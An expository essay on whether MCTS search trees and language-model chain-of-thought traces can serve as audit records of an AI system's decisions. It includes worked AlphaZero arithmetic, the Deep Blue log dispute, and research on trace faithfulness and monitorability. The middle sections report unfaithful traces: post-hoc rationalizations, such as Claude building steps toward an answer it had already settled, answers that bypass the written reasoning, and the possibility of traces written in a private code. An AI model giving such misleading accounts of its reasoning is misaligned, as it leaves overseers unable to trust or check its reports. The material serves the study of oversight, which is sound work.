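# Search trees and chains of thought as records of how an AI system reached a decision

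## Two kinds of record and what an auditor would ask of them

An AI system that chooses among options can leave a record of how it chose. Programs that play board games by looking ahead leave a search tree, a branching structure of possible continuations with numbers on every branch. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. This is text that works through the problem in ordinary words. An auditor who wants to know why a system made a choice will use whichever record exists.

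A search tree and a chain of thought can look much alike. A language model playing a board game will write that if it plays here, the opponent will reply there, which reads like a search tree in prose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, collected 9,696 traces from models playing a four-in-a-row game and caution that a trace resembling search "may or may not be what determines the final choice". The reason for doubt lies in how each kind of record is produced.

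### How a tree search picks a move

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is the standard example. Given only the rules, it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, then beat a world-champion program in each (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

The system's central component is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters come from training. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, called the prior, and a value estimate, a single number for the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Writers often describe a policy network that supplies the priors and a separate value network that supplies the scores, but in AlphaZero one network produces both, through what *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in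 AlphaZero* (2021) calls the "policy head" and "value head". The network must be trained separately for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, though the search around it stays the same.

A program could simply play the move with the highest prior. AlphaZero instead uses the network to steer a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of continuations one simulation at a time. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), splits a simulation into four phases:

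- Selection: the program walks down the tree from the current position, at each step taking the move that scores best on a formula favouring high values, high priors and few earlier visits.
- Expansion: on reaching a position that is new to the tree, the program adds it.
- Evaluation: the network scores the new position.
- Backup: the program carries that score back up the path it came by and updates the statistics of every move along the way.

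*AlphaViT* (2024), which presents a program built on AlphaZero's design, lists four statistics for each move: the visit count N, the total value W, the mean value Q = W/N, and the prior. Each simulation that passes through a move adds one to N and adds the new score to W. Silver and colleagues allowed 800 simulations per move in training.

When the simulations end, the program applies a fixed rule to the visit counts at the top of the tree. In match play, it makes the move with the most visits. The selection formula keeps sending simulations towards moves whose average value stays high, so a move with many visits usually still looked good after many continuations. In training, the program draws its move at random, in proportion to the counts, so that its games vary. *Diversifying AI* (2023), which adapts AlphaZero for more varied chess, confines such draws to the first 30 moves of a game.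 For those moves, the tree gives only the probability of each choice, so an auditor would also need a record of the random draw. An auditor can also follow the preferred move at each level down the tree to find the principal variation, which is the line of play the search predicts.

### How a language model writes a trace and an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, it passes the prompt and all the tokens so far through a stack of layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. The layers pass long lists of numbers, called hidden activations, to one another. These exist for every token, but in ordinary use nobody reads them. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that there are "billions of computations" behind each word, in a form that even the developers cannot interpret.

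The chain of thought comes out of this process just as the answer does. In an example from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, the prompt asks for the sum of 625126 and 542611. The trace adds the numbers digit by digit, beginning with 6 + 1 = 7 in the ones place, and the answer follows: 1167737. To the model this is all one sequence. *CausalFlip* (2026) puts the point formally by splitting a single output into reasoning tokens s and answer tokens y. With x for the prompt, the probability of the whole output is

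p(s, y | x) = p(s | x) · p(y | x, s).

The main difference from AlphaZero is that no separate rule derives the answer from the finished trace. The network that wrote the trace also writes the answer, and the second factor still includes x.

Writing a longer chain of thought gives a model more passes through its layers. Each pass has a fixed depth, so the model cannot take more steps within one pass when a problem is hard, a limit that *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) draws from results in complexity theory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the text as working memory because, in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, a result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it in again.

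Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long traces. Korbak and colleagues explain that this training mostly rewards the final answer, so the trace changes in whatever way helps the model reach a good one. The training doesn't directly reward the trace for describing the model's own workings accurately. Auditors also can't always see the full trace. Chen and colleagues ran 27 models in their tournament but could analyse the traces of only 14, because the proprietary models returned summaries that left out the intermediate steps.

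### Two routes from prompt to answer

The prompt can influence the answer through the written trace or by a shortcut path that bypasses the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical symptom of the shortcut path, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer while the trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

Bao and colleagues sort models' behaviour into four types, according to which causal links exist between the prompt, the trace and the answer. In a causal chain, the answer depends on the trace alone. With a common cause, the prompt produces both the trace and the answer, but the trace doesn't influence the answer; in their terms, the model is "explaining" rather than reasoning. In a full connection, the prompt influences the trace, and both influence the answer. In isolation, the answer depends on neither the trace nor the wording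 of the instructions. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) interprets this last type as the model having memorized a question together with its answer.

The same model can rely on its written reasoning for one task and not for another. Bao and colleagues took traces written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, replaced the numbers in them with random digits, and had the model answer from the altered text. On grade-school word problems, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8%, so those answers clearly depended on the trace. On the addition of long numbers, accuracy went from 78.2% to 76.4%, a difference too small to count as an effect. The model had written out careful digit-by-digit sums and apparently not used them. GPT-3.5 is an old model that wasn't trained for long reasoning, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but nothing in the appearance of its traces showed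 whether a given answer depended on them.

The hidden activations don't fit neatly into three categories either. When a transformer writes its answer, it draws on both the words and the activations at earlier positions, so information can travel alongside the trace without appearing in it. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) tested for this directly. The researchers ran modestly sized open models with and without a trace. Layer by layer, they copied activations from the run without a trace into the trace's positions in the other run, then measured how much more probability the reference answer lost than when they did the same at randomly chosen positions elsewhere. In most of the models, the extra loss appeared only in a narrow band of layers, and in some it was close to zero. This might mean that the model bypassed its own text, or that an earlier layer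 had already moved the relevant information out of the trace. The researchers warn against treating a low score at one layer as proof of a bypass.

### Three questions about any record

An auditor can ask three separate questions about a record of a decision. The first is whether the record is causally determining, meaning that a stated rule produces the decision from the record, so changing the record can change the decision in a predictable way. The second is whether the record is complete, meaning that it contains every factor that made a difference. The third is whether a person can understand what its entries mean.

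Determining a decision is different from giving reasons for it, as a council vote and a judge's opinion show. Suppose a town council votes seven to four to build a road. Under majority rule, the tally determines the decision, and moving two votes to the other side would reverse it. But the tally does not record why the seven voted as they did, whether because of the traffic figures or as a favour to a builder. A judge's written opinion does give reasons, and anyone with patience can read them. But the judge may have made up her mind at the hearing and found the arguments afterwards, or may have been swayed by something she left out. Deleting a paragraph from the archived opinion would not show what she would have decided without that argument.

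Whether a record is complete depends on how far back the auditor wants to trace the decision. The council's tally has everything needed to apply the majority rule but doesn't show what moved the voters. Similarly, a search tree has all the counts the final rule uses but doesn't show why the network scored a position as it did. For reasoning traces, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that full completeness is the wrong demand, since an explanation in words compresses the process behind it and has to leave things out. That is fair, but some omissions matter more than others. If a trace on a loan application discusses only income and debts when the applicant's postcode tipped the answer, the auditor misses the factor they most needed to find.

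Reading the entries is a separate difficulty. At tournament settings, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second for a minute, or nearly five million per move, each with a well-defined score but no words. A chain-of-thought trace is short by comparison and in plain English. Korbak and colleagues think people can, by default, understand what current models write because the models learned from human text, but they add that a model could in principle use words in a private sense that no reader would decode. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores traces separately for legibility (roughly, whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (roughly, whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). High scores on both would not show whether the model used any of that reasoning.

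### Faithful traces and valid ones

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. A trace is valid when its steps are correct and lead to the stated answer, whatever caused that answer. Nwadike and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two, and a simple arithmetic example shows why.

12 × 15 = 120 + 60 = 180

Suppose a model writes 12 × 15 = 120 + 60 = 180. The trace is valid because every step is correct, but it is unfaithful if the model took 180 from a note in the prompt and added the working for show. If the model instead writes 12 × 15 = 120 + 50 = 170, and relied on the mistaken 50 to get there, the trace is faithful but invalid. This second trace is more useful to someone trying to find out what went wrong.

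Checking the sums therefore cannot establish faithfulness. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this point about consistent chains in general and proposes the stricter test of altering a middle step and seeing what the model does next. An auditor could replace 60 with 70 and let the model finish the line. If it ends at 190, the answer follows the trace. If it still ends at 180, the answer probably came from the question, although a careful model might also have detected and corrected the error.

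One kind of unfaithful trace is a post-hoc rationalization, a justification written for an answer that was already settled by other means. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines it by the steps being "retroactively constructed" around a predetermined answer. Anthropic's researchers report such a case in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, where Claude first arrives at the number a calculation should end on and then works out steps that lead there. Those steps may still be correct. An auditor also could not certify a model's faithfulness once and for all, because it varies with the task and the structure of the trace, according to the research that *Lie to Me* (2026) surveys.

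### The question and four answers to it

An auditor with a search tree from match play can reproduce the move by applying the final selection rule to the stored visit counts. The question is whether reasoning traces, which can look much like search, can be audited the same way.

Some hold that a search tree is the decision itself, because a fixed rule turns its statistics into the move. Sceptics reply that the tree records the calculation but not the reasons, which lie inside a network nobody can read. Some researchers regard a chain of thought as only testimony, an account of the decision that may be true or false and needs corroboration. Others hold that it is part of how the model reaches the decision when the problem takes more steps than the model can carry out in its hidden activations alone.

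## The view that a search tree is the decision itself

The case for treating a search tree as the decision itself rests on AlphaZero's final rule for choosing a move in match play, which uses only the visit counts at the top of the tree. The counts don't need to be checked as a description of the decision, because they are what the program used to make it.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares the strength of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends, with and without its search. The network by itself, always playing its highest-prior move, reached a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. With search, the program reached 5,185. A gap of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, so with a gap of more than 2,000 the network alone would almost never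 win. The search could hardly add that much strength without often replacing the network's first choice, so it probably did more than confirm moves the network had already settled on.

### One simulation in detail

On its way down the tree, the program computes a score for every legal move a at each position s and follows the move with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

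Q is the move's average value so far, P is its prior, and N is its visit count. The total visits are the sum of the visit counts of all moves from s, and c is a setting that controls how strongly the program explores.

The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely visited. Each visit to a move raises its N and shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves raise the total and increase the bonus again. The score of a rarely visited move therefore rises until the program visits it. Over a long search, the bonus for a frequently visited move shrinks, and its average value determines how often the program returns to it.

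When the program reaches a position that is new to the tree, it creates an entry for each legal move there, with N, W and Q set to zero and P set to the prior the network has just supplied. If the game is over in that position, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's value.

On the way back up the tree, the program might reach a move with four visits and a total value of 1.2, for an average of 0.3. A new evaluation of 0.8 brings the move to five visits, a total of 2.0 and an average of 0.4. In a two-player game, the program flips the evaluation's sign at each level, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

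### A search of ten simulations

In this example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0.1, every one through B returns 0.5, and every one through C would return −0.2. In a real search these values would vary between simulations, but fixing them keeps the arithmetic short. We set c to 1 and the Q of unvisited moves to 0. The term under the square root is one plus the visits so far, because otherwise every bonus would be zero on the first simulation and all three moves would tie.

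| Simulation | Visits before (A, B, C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.141 | A |
| 3 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.446 | 0.520 | 0.173 | B |
| 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | B |
| 5 | 2, 2, 0 | 0.547 | 0.724 | 0.224 | B |
| 6 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.590 | 0.684 | 0.245 | B |
| 7 | 2, 4, 0 | 0.629 | 0.659 | 0.265 | B |
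| 8 | 2, 5, 0 | 0.666 | 0.641 | 0.283 | A |
| 9 | 3, 5, 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 | 0.300 | B |
| 10 | 3, 6, 0 | 0.574 | 0.636 | 0.316 | B |

A scores higher at first because of its prior alone. Two visits shrink its bonus, and its average value of 0.1 adds little, so the untried B scores higher on the third simulation. B returns 0.5, and the search chooses it for five simulations in a row. By the eighth, A's bonus has grown enough that the search visits it again. A returns 0.1 again, and the search goes back to B.

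The visit counts for A, B and C end at 3, 7 and 0, so the program plays B, although the network gave A twice B's prior. If time had run out after two simulations, the program would have played A. An auditor can see from C's count of zero that the search never examined C. If the search had continued on the same assumptions, it would have first visited C at simulation 33.

### From visit counts to a move

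In its general form, the final rule gives each move a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. With τ at 1, the program in the example would play A 30% of the time and B 70%. With τ at 0.5, it squares the counts, and the probabilities become about 16% and 84%. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most visited move approaches 100%. Silver and colleagues used a temperature near zero when they tested AlphaGo Zero's networks against one another, because it gives the strongest play.

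Visit counts are a safer basis for choosing a move than the average values the tree also stores, because an average can come from very few simulations. A single lucky evaluation of 0.9 gives a move an average of 0.9, whereas a high visit count takes many simulations.

The drawback of choosing by visit count is delay. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) points out that when the search finds a promising new position late on, the program may need many more simulations before the counts reflect it. The paper also stresses that the average values influence the decision only indirectly, by steering the visits. An auditor shouldn't be surprised, then, to find a stored tree in which the chosen move has many visits but another move has a slightly better average.

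### Reading the principal variation

Below B, the tree also holds the opponent's replies. Suppose there are two, X with a prior of 0.7 and Y with a prior of 0.3. B's first visit only added the position after B to the tree, so the other six simulations went on to a reply. Every evaluation below B is still 0.5 for the program, which is −0.5 for the opponent. The program applies the same selection formula from the opponent's side and selects X, Y, X, X, X and Y in turn, so X ends with four visits and Y with two.

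The principal variation is therefore B and then X. The choice of B rests on ten simulations and the choice of X on six. One of X's four visits only added the position after X, which leaves three simulations to explore the program's reply, so a third move in the line would have at most three visits.

Visits also thin out with depth in larger searches. If the preferred move takes half the visits at every level, a search of 800 simulations gives 400 visits to the first move of the line, 200 to the second and about three to the eighth. The end of a long principal variation is therefore close to what the network would output without search, and a few more simulations could easily change it.

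In addition, the program has decided on only the first move in the line, B, and has predicted the later ones, including X. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) shows the principal variation from one position in an informal game between AlphaGo, the earliest program in this family, and Fan Hui, then the European Go champion. Fan Hui didn't play the reply AlphaGo had predicted, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred the predicted move.

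### What an auditor can do with a stored tree

The simplest audit is to apply the final rule again. If the visit counts are 3, 7 and 0 and the rule is to play the most visited move, anyone can confirm that the program should have played B. If the game record shows A, something other than the stated rule determined the move.

An auditor can also see which component favoured which move. For the position from the Fan Hui game, Silver and colleagues show the value network's score for each possible next position, the averages after search, the policy network's priors and the share of simulations each move received. A reader can check whether the chosen move was already a network's favourite or moved ahead during the search. The tree does not record why the networks gave those scores and priors.

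Questions about what the program would have done with different evaluations also have exact answers. If B's evaluations had been 0 instead of 0.5, the ten simulations would have given visit counts of 8, 2 and 0, and the program would have played A. If C's value had been +0.9 instead of −0.2, nothing would have changed, because C's low prior kept every simulation from reaching it. An auditor has to rerun the search to answer such questions, because the final rule uses only the visit counts, and editing B's average in the finished tree would not change them.

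The rerun also shows when the preference changed from A to B. In the example, B first outscored A on the third simulation, had as many visits as A after the fourth, and had more after the fifth. The final counts alone do not show this, because three visits to A and seven to B could have come in many different orders.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, traced turning points like this in KataGo, a strong open-source Go program derived from AlphaZero. They used endgame puzzles for which a separate solver identifies the winning moves, and followed each candidate move's visits and estimated values through searches of more than 200,000 visits. In one puzzle, the estimated value of the winning move, P9, rose sharply after 1,600 visits, and KataGo began to choose it. With deeper search P9's value fell again, and KataGo switched to C5, which loses. In another puzzle, a losing move with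 a low prior gradually received more of the search, and after 25,600 visits it received nearly all of it.

These mistakes don't count against the view that the tree is the decision, because a tree full of bad evaluations determines the move just as strictly as an accurate one. The records let Husna and Müller see that KataGo gave winning and losing moves in the first puzzle nearly the same high estimates, which is a more specific diagnosis than knowing only that it lost.

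Software can turn the stored statistics into sentences. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, built a program that does this for Ludii, a system that contains more than 1,400 games. It fills in text templates from the search data. In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, it reported that the chosen move had an estimated win probability of 54.04% and that one alternative was better by 0.02% but had fewer visits. The program writes its sentences after the decision, so they are literally post hoc, but their figures come from the data that the search used to choose the move.

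### What "by construction" assumes

Supporters of this view say that a search tree explains the move because the program uses the tree to choose it. The tree explains the move to an auditor only if the auditor knows how the particular program works and has a log complete enough for the audit. To recompute a move from a finished tree, the auditor needs the counts at the top of the tree, the rule that selects a move from them, the method of breaking ties and any random draw. Replaying the search that produced the counts requires a record of everything that affected its path.

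#### The rule that picks the move

Some engines depart from the usual rule of playing the most visited move and instead play the move with the highest lower confidence bound. This bound is the move's average value minus a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as visits accumulate. Suppose one move has 500 visits and an average of 0.40, while another, whose average rose late in the search, has 400 visits and an average of 0.46. With margins of 0.02 and 0.03, the bounds are 0.38 and 0.43, so the engine plays the second move even though it has fewer visits. An auditor who assumed the usual rule could wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with the record.

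Gumbel variants of AlphaZero add random noise to the priors, eliminate the weaker candidates in rounds and play the remaining candidate with the best combination of noise, prior and value. The last few candidates have about the same number of visits, so visit counts don't determine which one the program plays.

The choice of rule can affect the move even when the tree is identical. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* proposes a variant, ACT, that computes the probability of each move from the priors and average values and ignores the visit distribution. With the ten-simulation tree, and C's value still at its initial 0, a system using this rule would play B about two-thirds of the time, A a little under a third, and C about 4%, although the search never visited C. A system that sampled moves in proportion to visits would never play C. The record should therefore include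 the rule, because the tree alone doesn't determine the move.

Some programs keep extra statistics that steer the search. In one example from Kowalski and colleagues, a program playing Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, chose a move with an estimated win probability of 54.91% even though 95 other moves had higher estimates. The program was also using a second score, which counts the results of simulations where the move was played later as well as those where it was played first. The alternative with the highest estimate did slightly worse on that score. The choice would have looked like a malfunction in a log that recorded only win rates.

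The decision to resign usually has its own rule. AlphaGo Zero resigns when the values of both the current position and its best continuation fall below a threshold, so visit counts don't explain that decision.

#### Settings that change the search

A replay also needs the program's real settings, and published descriptions can mislead. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, found this out when DeepMind published its full AlphaZero paper. As they wrote on the project's blog, Lc0 (2018), they had worked from the earlier preprint and treated c as a constant. It turned out to grow as the search goes on. In the version of the formula that *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) gives,

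c(s) = log((total visits + 19,652 + 1) / 19,652) + 2.5

c starts at 2.5 and reaches about 8 after five million visits, so a replay with a fixed c would drift away from the original search.

The Leela developers had also thought that values in the search ran from −1 to 1, but they ran from 0 to 1. They called this a technical detail that leaves the algorithm unchanged but alters the meaning of some constants. In the ten-simulation example, the different scale changes the move. On the 0-to-1 scale, A's value of 0.1 becomes 0.55 and B's 0.5 becomes 0.75. If c stays at 1 and unvisited moves still start at 0, that starting value now means a certain loss instead of an even game. The search takes longer to try B and ends with 6 visits to A and 4 to B, so the program plays A.

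The move can also depend on how the code breaks ties in visit counts. With the original values and c doubled to 2, A and B finish with five visits each.

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game's rules, rescales each average by the lowest and highest values seen in the tree so far, because scores in many video games have no fixed range (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). The same average can therefore count for more or less depending on what the search has found by then. An auditor would have to replay the simulations in their original order to recover the scores that guided the search.

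#### Randomness, timing and missing branches

During training, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors at the top of the tree, with a weight of 25%, so that any move might be tried. If move A has a prior of 0.6 and draws a noise value of 0.1, the search uses 0.475. Rerunning the network would return 0.6, so the replay would be wrong from the first step. AlphaGo Zero also rotates or reflects the board at random before each evaluation, choosing among eight orientations, and the network may score them slightly differently. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero dropped the random orientations but kept the noise in training. A usable log has to include these random draws, or at least the seed that generated them.

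Parallel computing makes replay even harder. AlphaGo's final version ran simulations in 40 threads at once on a shared tree. To discourage threads from exploring the same branch, programs of this kind use a virtual loss, which temporarily lowers a move's score while a thread is exploring below it. The statistics a thread reads therefore depend on how far the other threads have progressed, which can vary with small differences in timing. When the program plays under a time limit, the hardware also affects how many simulations it completes. Husna and Müller ran each of their main experiments five times and averaged the results because KataGo's choices could change between runs.

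The auditor can still recompute a particular move, because the finished tree from any one run determines what the program played in that run. But the auditor can be less certain what a different value would have changed when the search wouldn't repeat exactly even with the same value.

After each move, AlphaGo Zero reuses the branch of the search tree that the game followed, including its statistics, and discards the rest. Suppose the program in the example plays B and the opponent replies X. The next search begins with the three simulations that had already gone beyond X, so its counts add up to more than the number of new simulations. The program discards the three visits to A, so an auditor who later asks why it rejected A needs a copy of the tree from before that point.

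Some programs also merge positions reachable by different orders of moves, which turns the tree into a graph. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero kept a table for recognising such positions. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, programs in MuZero's style usually keep the plain tree, partly because this keeps the visit counts at each position consistent. In a merged graph, the visits to a position may come from several orders of moves, so an auditor can't assign them all to the line they are reading.

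Developers can meet all of these conditions without much difficulty. The counts, settings, random draws and discarded branches all exist as definite numbers in the program's memory at some point, so the developer can save them. The main difficulty is storage, since a tournament search may add millions of positions for a single move. Search trees that fail an audit on these grounds usually do so because nobody saved the whole tree.

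### The Deep Blue logs

An audit also depends on access to the machine's records, as a dispute over IBM's chess computer Deep Blue shows. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match to Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he never recovered from the shock of the second game, in which he resigned a position that may have been a draw. Kasparov accused IBM of cheating and asked to see the computer's logs, which could show whether its own calculations had led to the moves he found suspicious. IBM did not hand them over during the match but later published them. By 2003 members of a computer chess forum were discussing the log of the second game.

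Deep Blue used alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs of its time, rather than MCTS. Alpha-beta search assumes that each player will choose the reply that is best for them. It scores the positions at the ends of its lines, passes the best achievable score up to the current position, and skips any branch it can prove inferior to one it has already examined. It compares candidate moves by score and keeps no visit counts. Each candidate's score comes from a single position at the end of its best line, so one mistaken evaluation can decide the move. AlphaZero averages over many positions, and Silver and colleagues suggest that its errors therefore tend to cancel out.

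The argument for the tree still applies to Deep Blue, since a fixed rule turned the search scores into a move. But Kasparov suspected human interference by IBM, and IBM supplied the logs. IBM retired the machine after the match and declined a rematch, so outsiders could not run the same positions on Deep Blue and compare the results. They could check the published logs for consistency, but they had to trust IBM that Deep Blue had produced them.

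## The view that a tree records the calculation but not the reasons

Suppose an auditor has a complete log, like the one Kasparov asked IBM for, and knows the rule that turned it into a move. In the ten-simulation example, the auditor could trace the choice of B back to its evaluations of 0.5. The log would show that the network returned that number, but not why B was worth 0.5.

Sceptics think people usually mean this last question when they ask for a reason. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) use a language model to put stored trees into words for ordinary users, because visit counts and value estimates "do not directly explain why one action was chosen". A chess player who asks why the program gave up a knight wants to hear about the exposed king, which the visit counts don't show.

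### Where the explanation stops

With some older programs, an auditor could also see what made up a position's score. The chess engine Stockfish 8, from 2016, scored positions with handcrafted terms for things like king safety and threats, so an auditor could break a score into these parts and see which of them made the difference. The terms are readable enough that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) used them to measure which chess concepts a neural network favours.

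The first AlphaGo also left something to inspect, because it scored positions partly with a value network and partly with rollouts, which are quick simulated games from the position to the end. Anyone could replay a rollout and see who won. AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts and scored positions with its network alone, which left less to inspect at the end of each line of play. Silver and colleagues report that it was the stronger program, winning 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

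The training process shows where the network's numbers come from, but only in bulk. For each position in a game against itself, AlphaGo Zero stores the move probabilities from its search, π, and the eventual result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity small, where v is the network's value and p(a) its prior for move a:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + a penalty on large parameters

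The first term pulls the value towards the result of the game, and the second pulls the priors towards the moves the search preferred. A value of 0.5 therefore summarises the results of many games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million of them in a three-day training run and 29 million in a longer one. Nobody can recover the games that produced the 0.5 from the number itself. The priors have an even longer history, because they were trained to match earlier search trees, whose numbers came from earlier versions of the network, going back to a first version with random parameters.

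### What the visit counts approximate

The visit counts look like the search's own contribution to the tree. But *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* proves that they follow closely from the priors and the average values. The paper considers a trade-off in which a player assigns a probability y(a) to each move so as to maximise

Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / y(a))

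The first sum is the average value the player can expect, which is highest if all the probability goes to the move with the best Q. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far y has moved from the prior P. It is zero when the two are equal. It grows without limit as y approaches zero for any move that has a positive prior, so the player never rules such a move out completely. The multiplier λ sets how much weight closeness to the prior receives:

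λ = c · √N / (number of legal moves + N)

Here N is the total number of visits and c is the exploration setting from the selection formula.

To solve the problem, consider raising y(a) very slightly. This adds to the total at a rate of Q(a) + λ · P(a) / y(a). At the best set of probabilities, the rate must be the same for every move, because otherwise the player could gain by shifting some probability from one move to another. If α is this common rate, then

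y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

and α takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 100%. A move gets a large share if its prior is high or if its value is close to α.

AlphaZero's selection formula moves the visits towards the solution of this equation, though the search never solves it. The paper adds one visit to each move's count, to avoid dividing by zero, and treats the resulting shares of visits as the y(a). The score in the selection formula then equals the rate above. Each simulation goes to the move with the highest rate, and the new visit lowers that rate, so the rates move closer together.

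In the ten-simulation tree, c is 1 and there are three legal moves, so λ is √10 / 13, or about 0.243. With C's value still at its initial 0, the probabilities add up to 100% when α is about 0.608.

| Move | Prior | Average value | Share from the formula | Share of visits, with one added per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 29% | 31% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 67% | 62% |
| C | 0.1 | 0 (unvisited) | 4% | 8% |

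After ten simulations, the shares already match the formula's fairly well, and C's 8% comes entirely from the added visit. If the values stayed fixed, no share could differ from the formula's by more than 15 percentage points after ten simulations, or by more than a quarter of a point after 800. In a real search the values keep changing, so the formula's shares change too, and the counts lag behind them.

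An auditor who knew only the priors, the average values and the number of simulations could predict the visit counts fairly well. The average values are averages of network outputs, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game and the rules determine the result. So almost every number in the tree traces back to the network's priors and values, which are both opaque. The search chooses which positions to send to the network and does arithmetic on its outputs.

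Sceptics can overstate this point, because the choice of positions matters a lot. B's average comes from particular continuations, and a search that explored different ones would have produced a different number. The prior also matters less as the search goes on, because λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. After 800 simulations with the same evaluations, the formula would give B about 94%, A about 5% and C under 1%, although A started with twice B's prior.

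### Strength without a tree

Sceptics argue that a record of a program's search leaves out much of what there is to know about its moves, because much of its skill can lie in its network. Search added more than 2,000 rating points to AlphaGo Zero's network, but the network also played well without it. Its rating without search was 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that defeated Fan Hui in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors. With a lead of 89 points, AlphaGo Fan would win only about five games in eight against a network that just played its first choice.

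In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to build a strong chess program that does not search. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that does search, spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion scores. The program plays the legal move for which the transformer predicts the highest win percentage. Against humans on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 at blitz, a fast form of chess, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level.

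Against other programs on the same site, the program's rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs may punish tactical mistakes more harshly, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents are hard to compare. The program also had some help from search. It tended to play without making progress in positions it was winning easily, so when its five best moves all had predicted win percentages above 99%, Stockfish checked them and picked one. The 2895 rating is also not comparable with the ratings on engine lists, such as the 3652 that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) gives for Stockfish in April 2026.

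Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search, which gives a cleaner comparison.

| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy output only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output only | 2418 | 95.9% |
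| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer without search | 2299 | 95.4% |

Search still adds between 440 and 693 points, depending on the program and on which output it is compared with. But Leela's value output alone comes within about 50 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. The researchers warn that the programs differ in training and in the information they receive, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, a better network can evidently provide much of the strength that a weaker program gains by searching.

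The transformer without search is also a problem for the view that a tree explains a move because it determines the move. The transformer's record is a list of about 30 win percentages, one for each legal move. A fixed rule turns this list into a move, except in positions where Stockfish is used. The list is far shorter than AlphaZero's tree, but it determines the move just as much. Few people would say that it explains the move. If the tree explains more than the list does, it must be for some reason other than that it determines the move.

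### Look-ahead inside the network

The tree shows the program looking ahead, but some of the looking ahead can take place inside the network, where the tree doesn't record it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves for Leela, with the search switched off. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a word, so researchers can examine the activations belonging to a single square.

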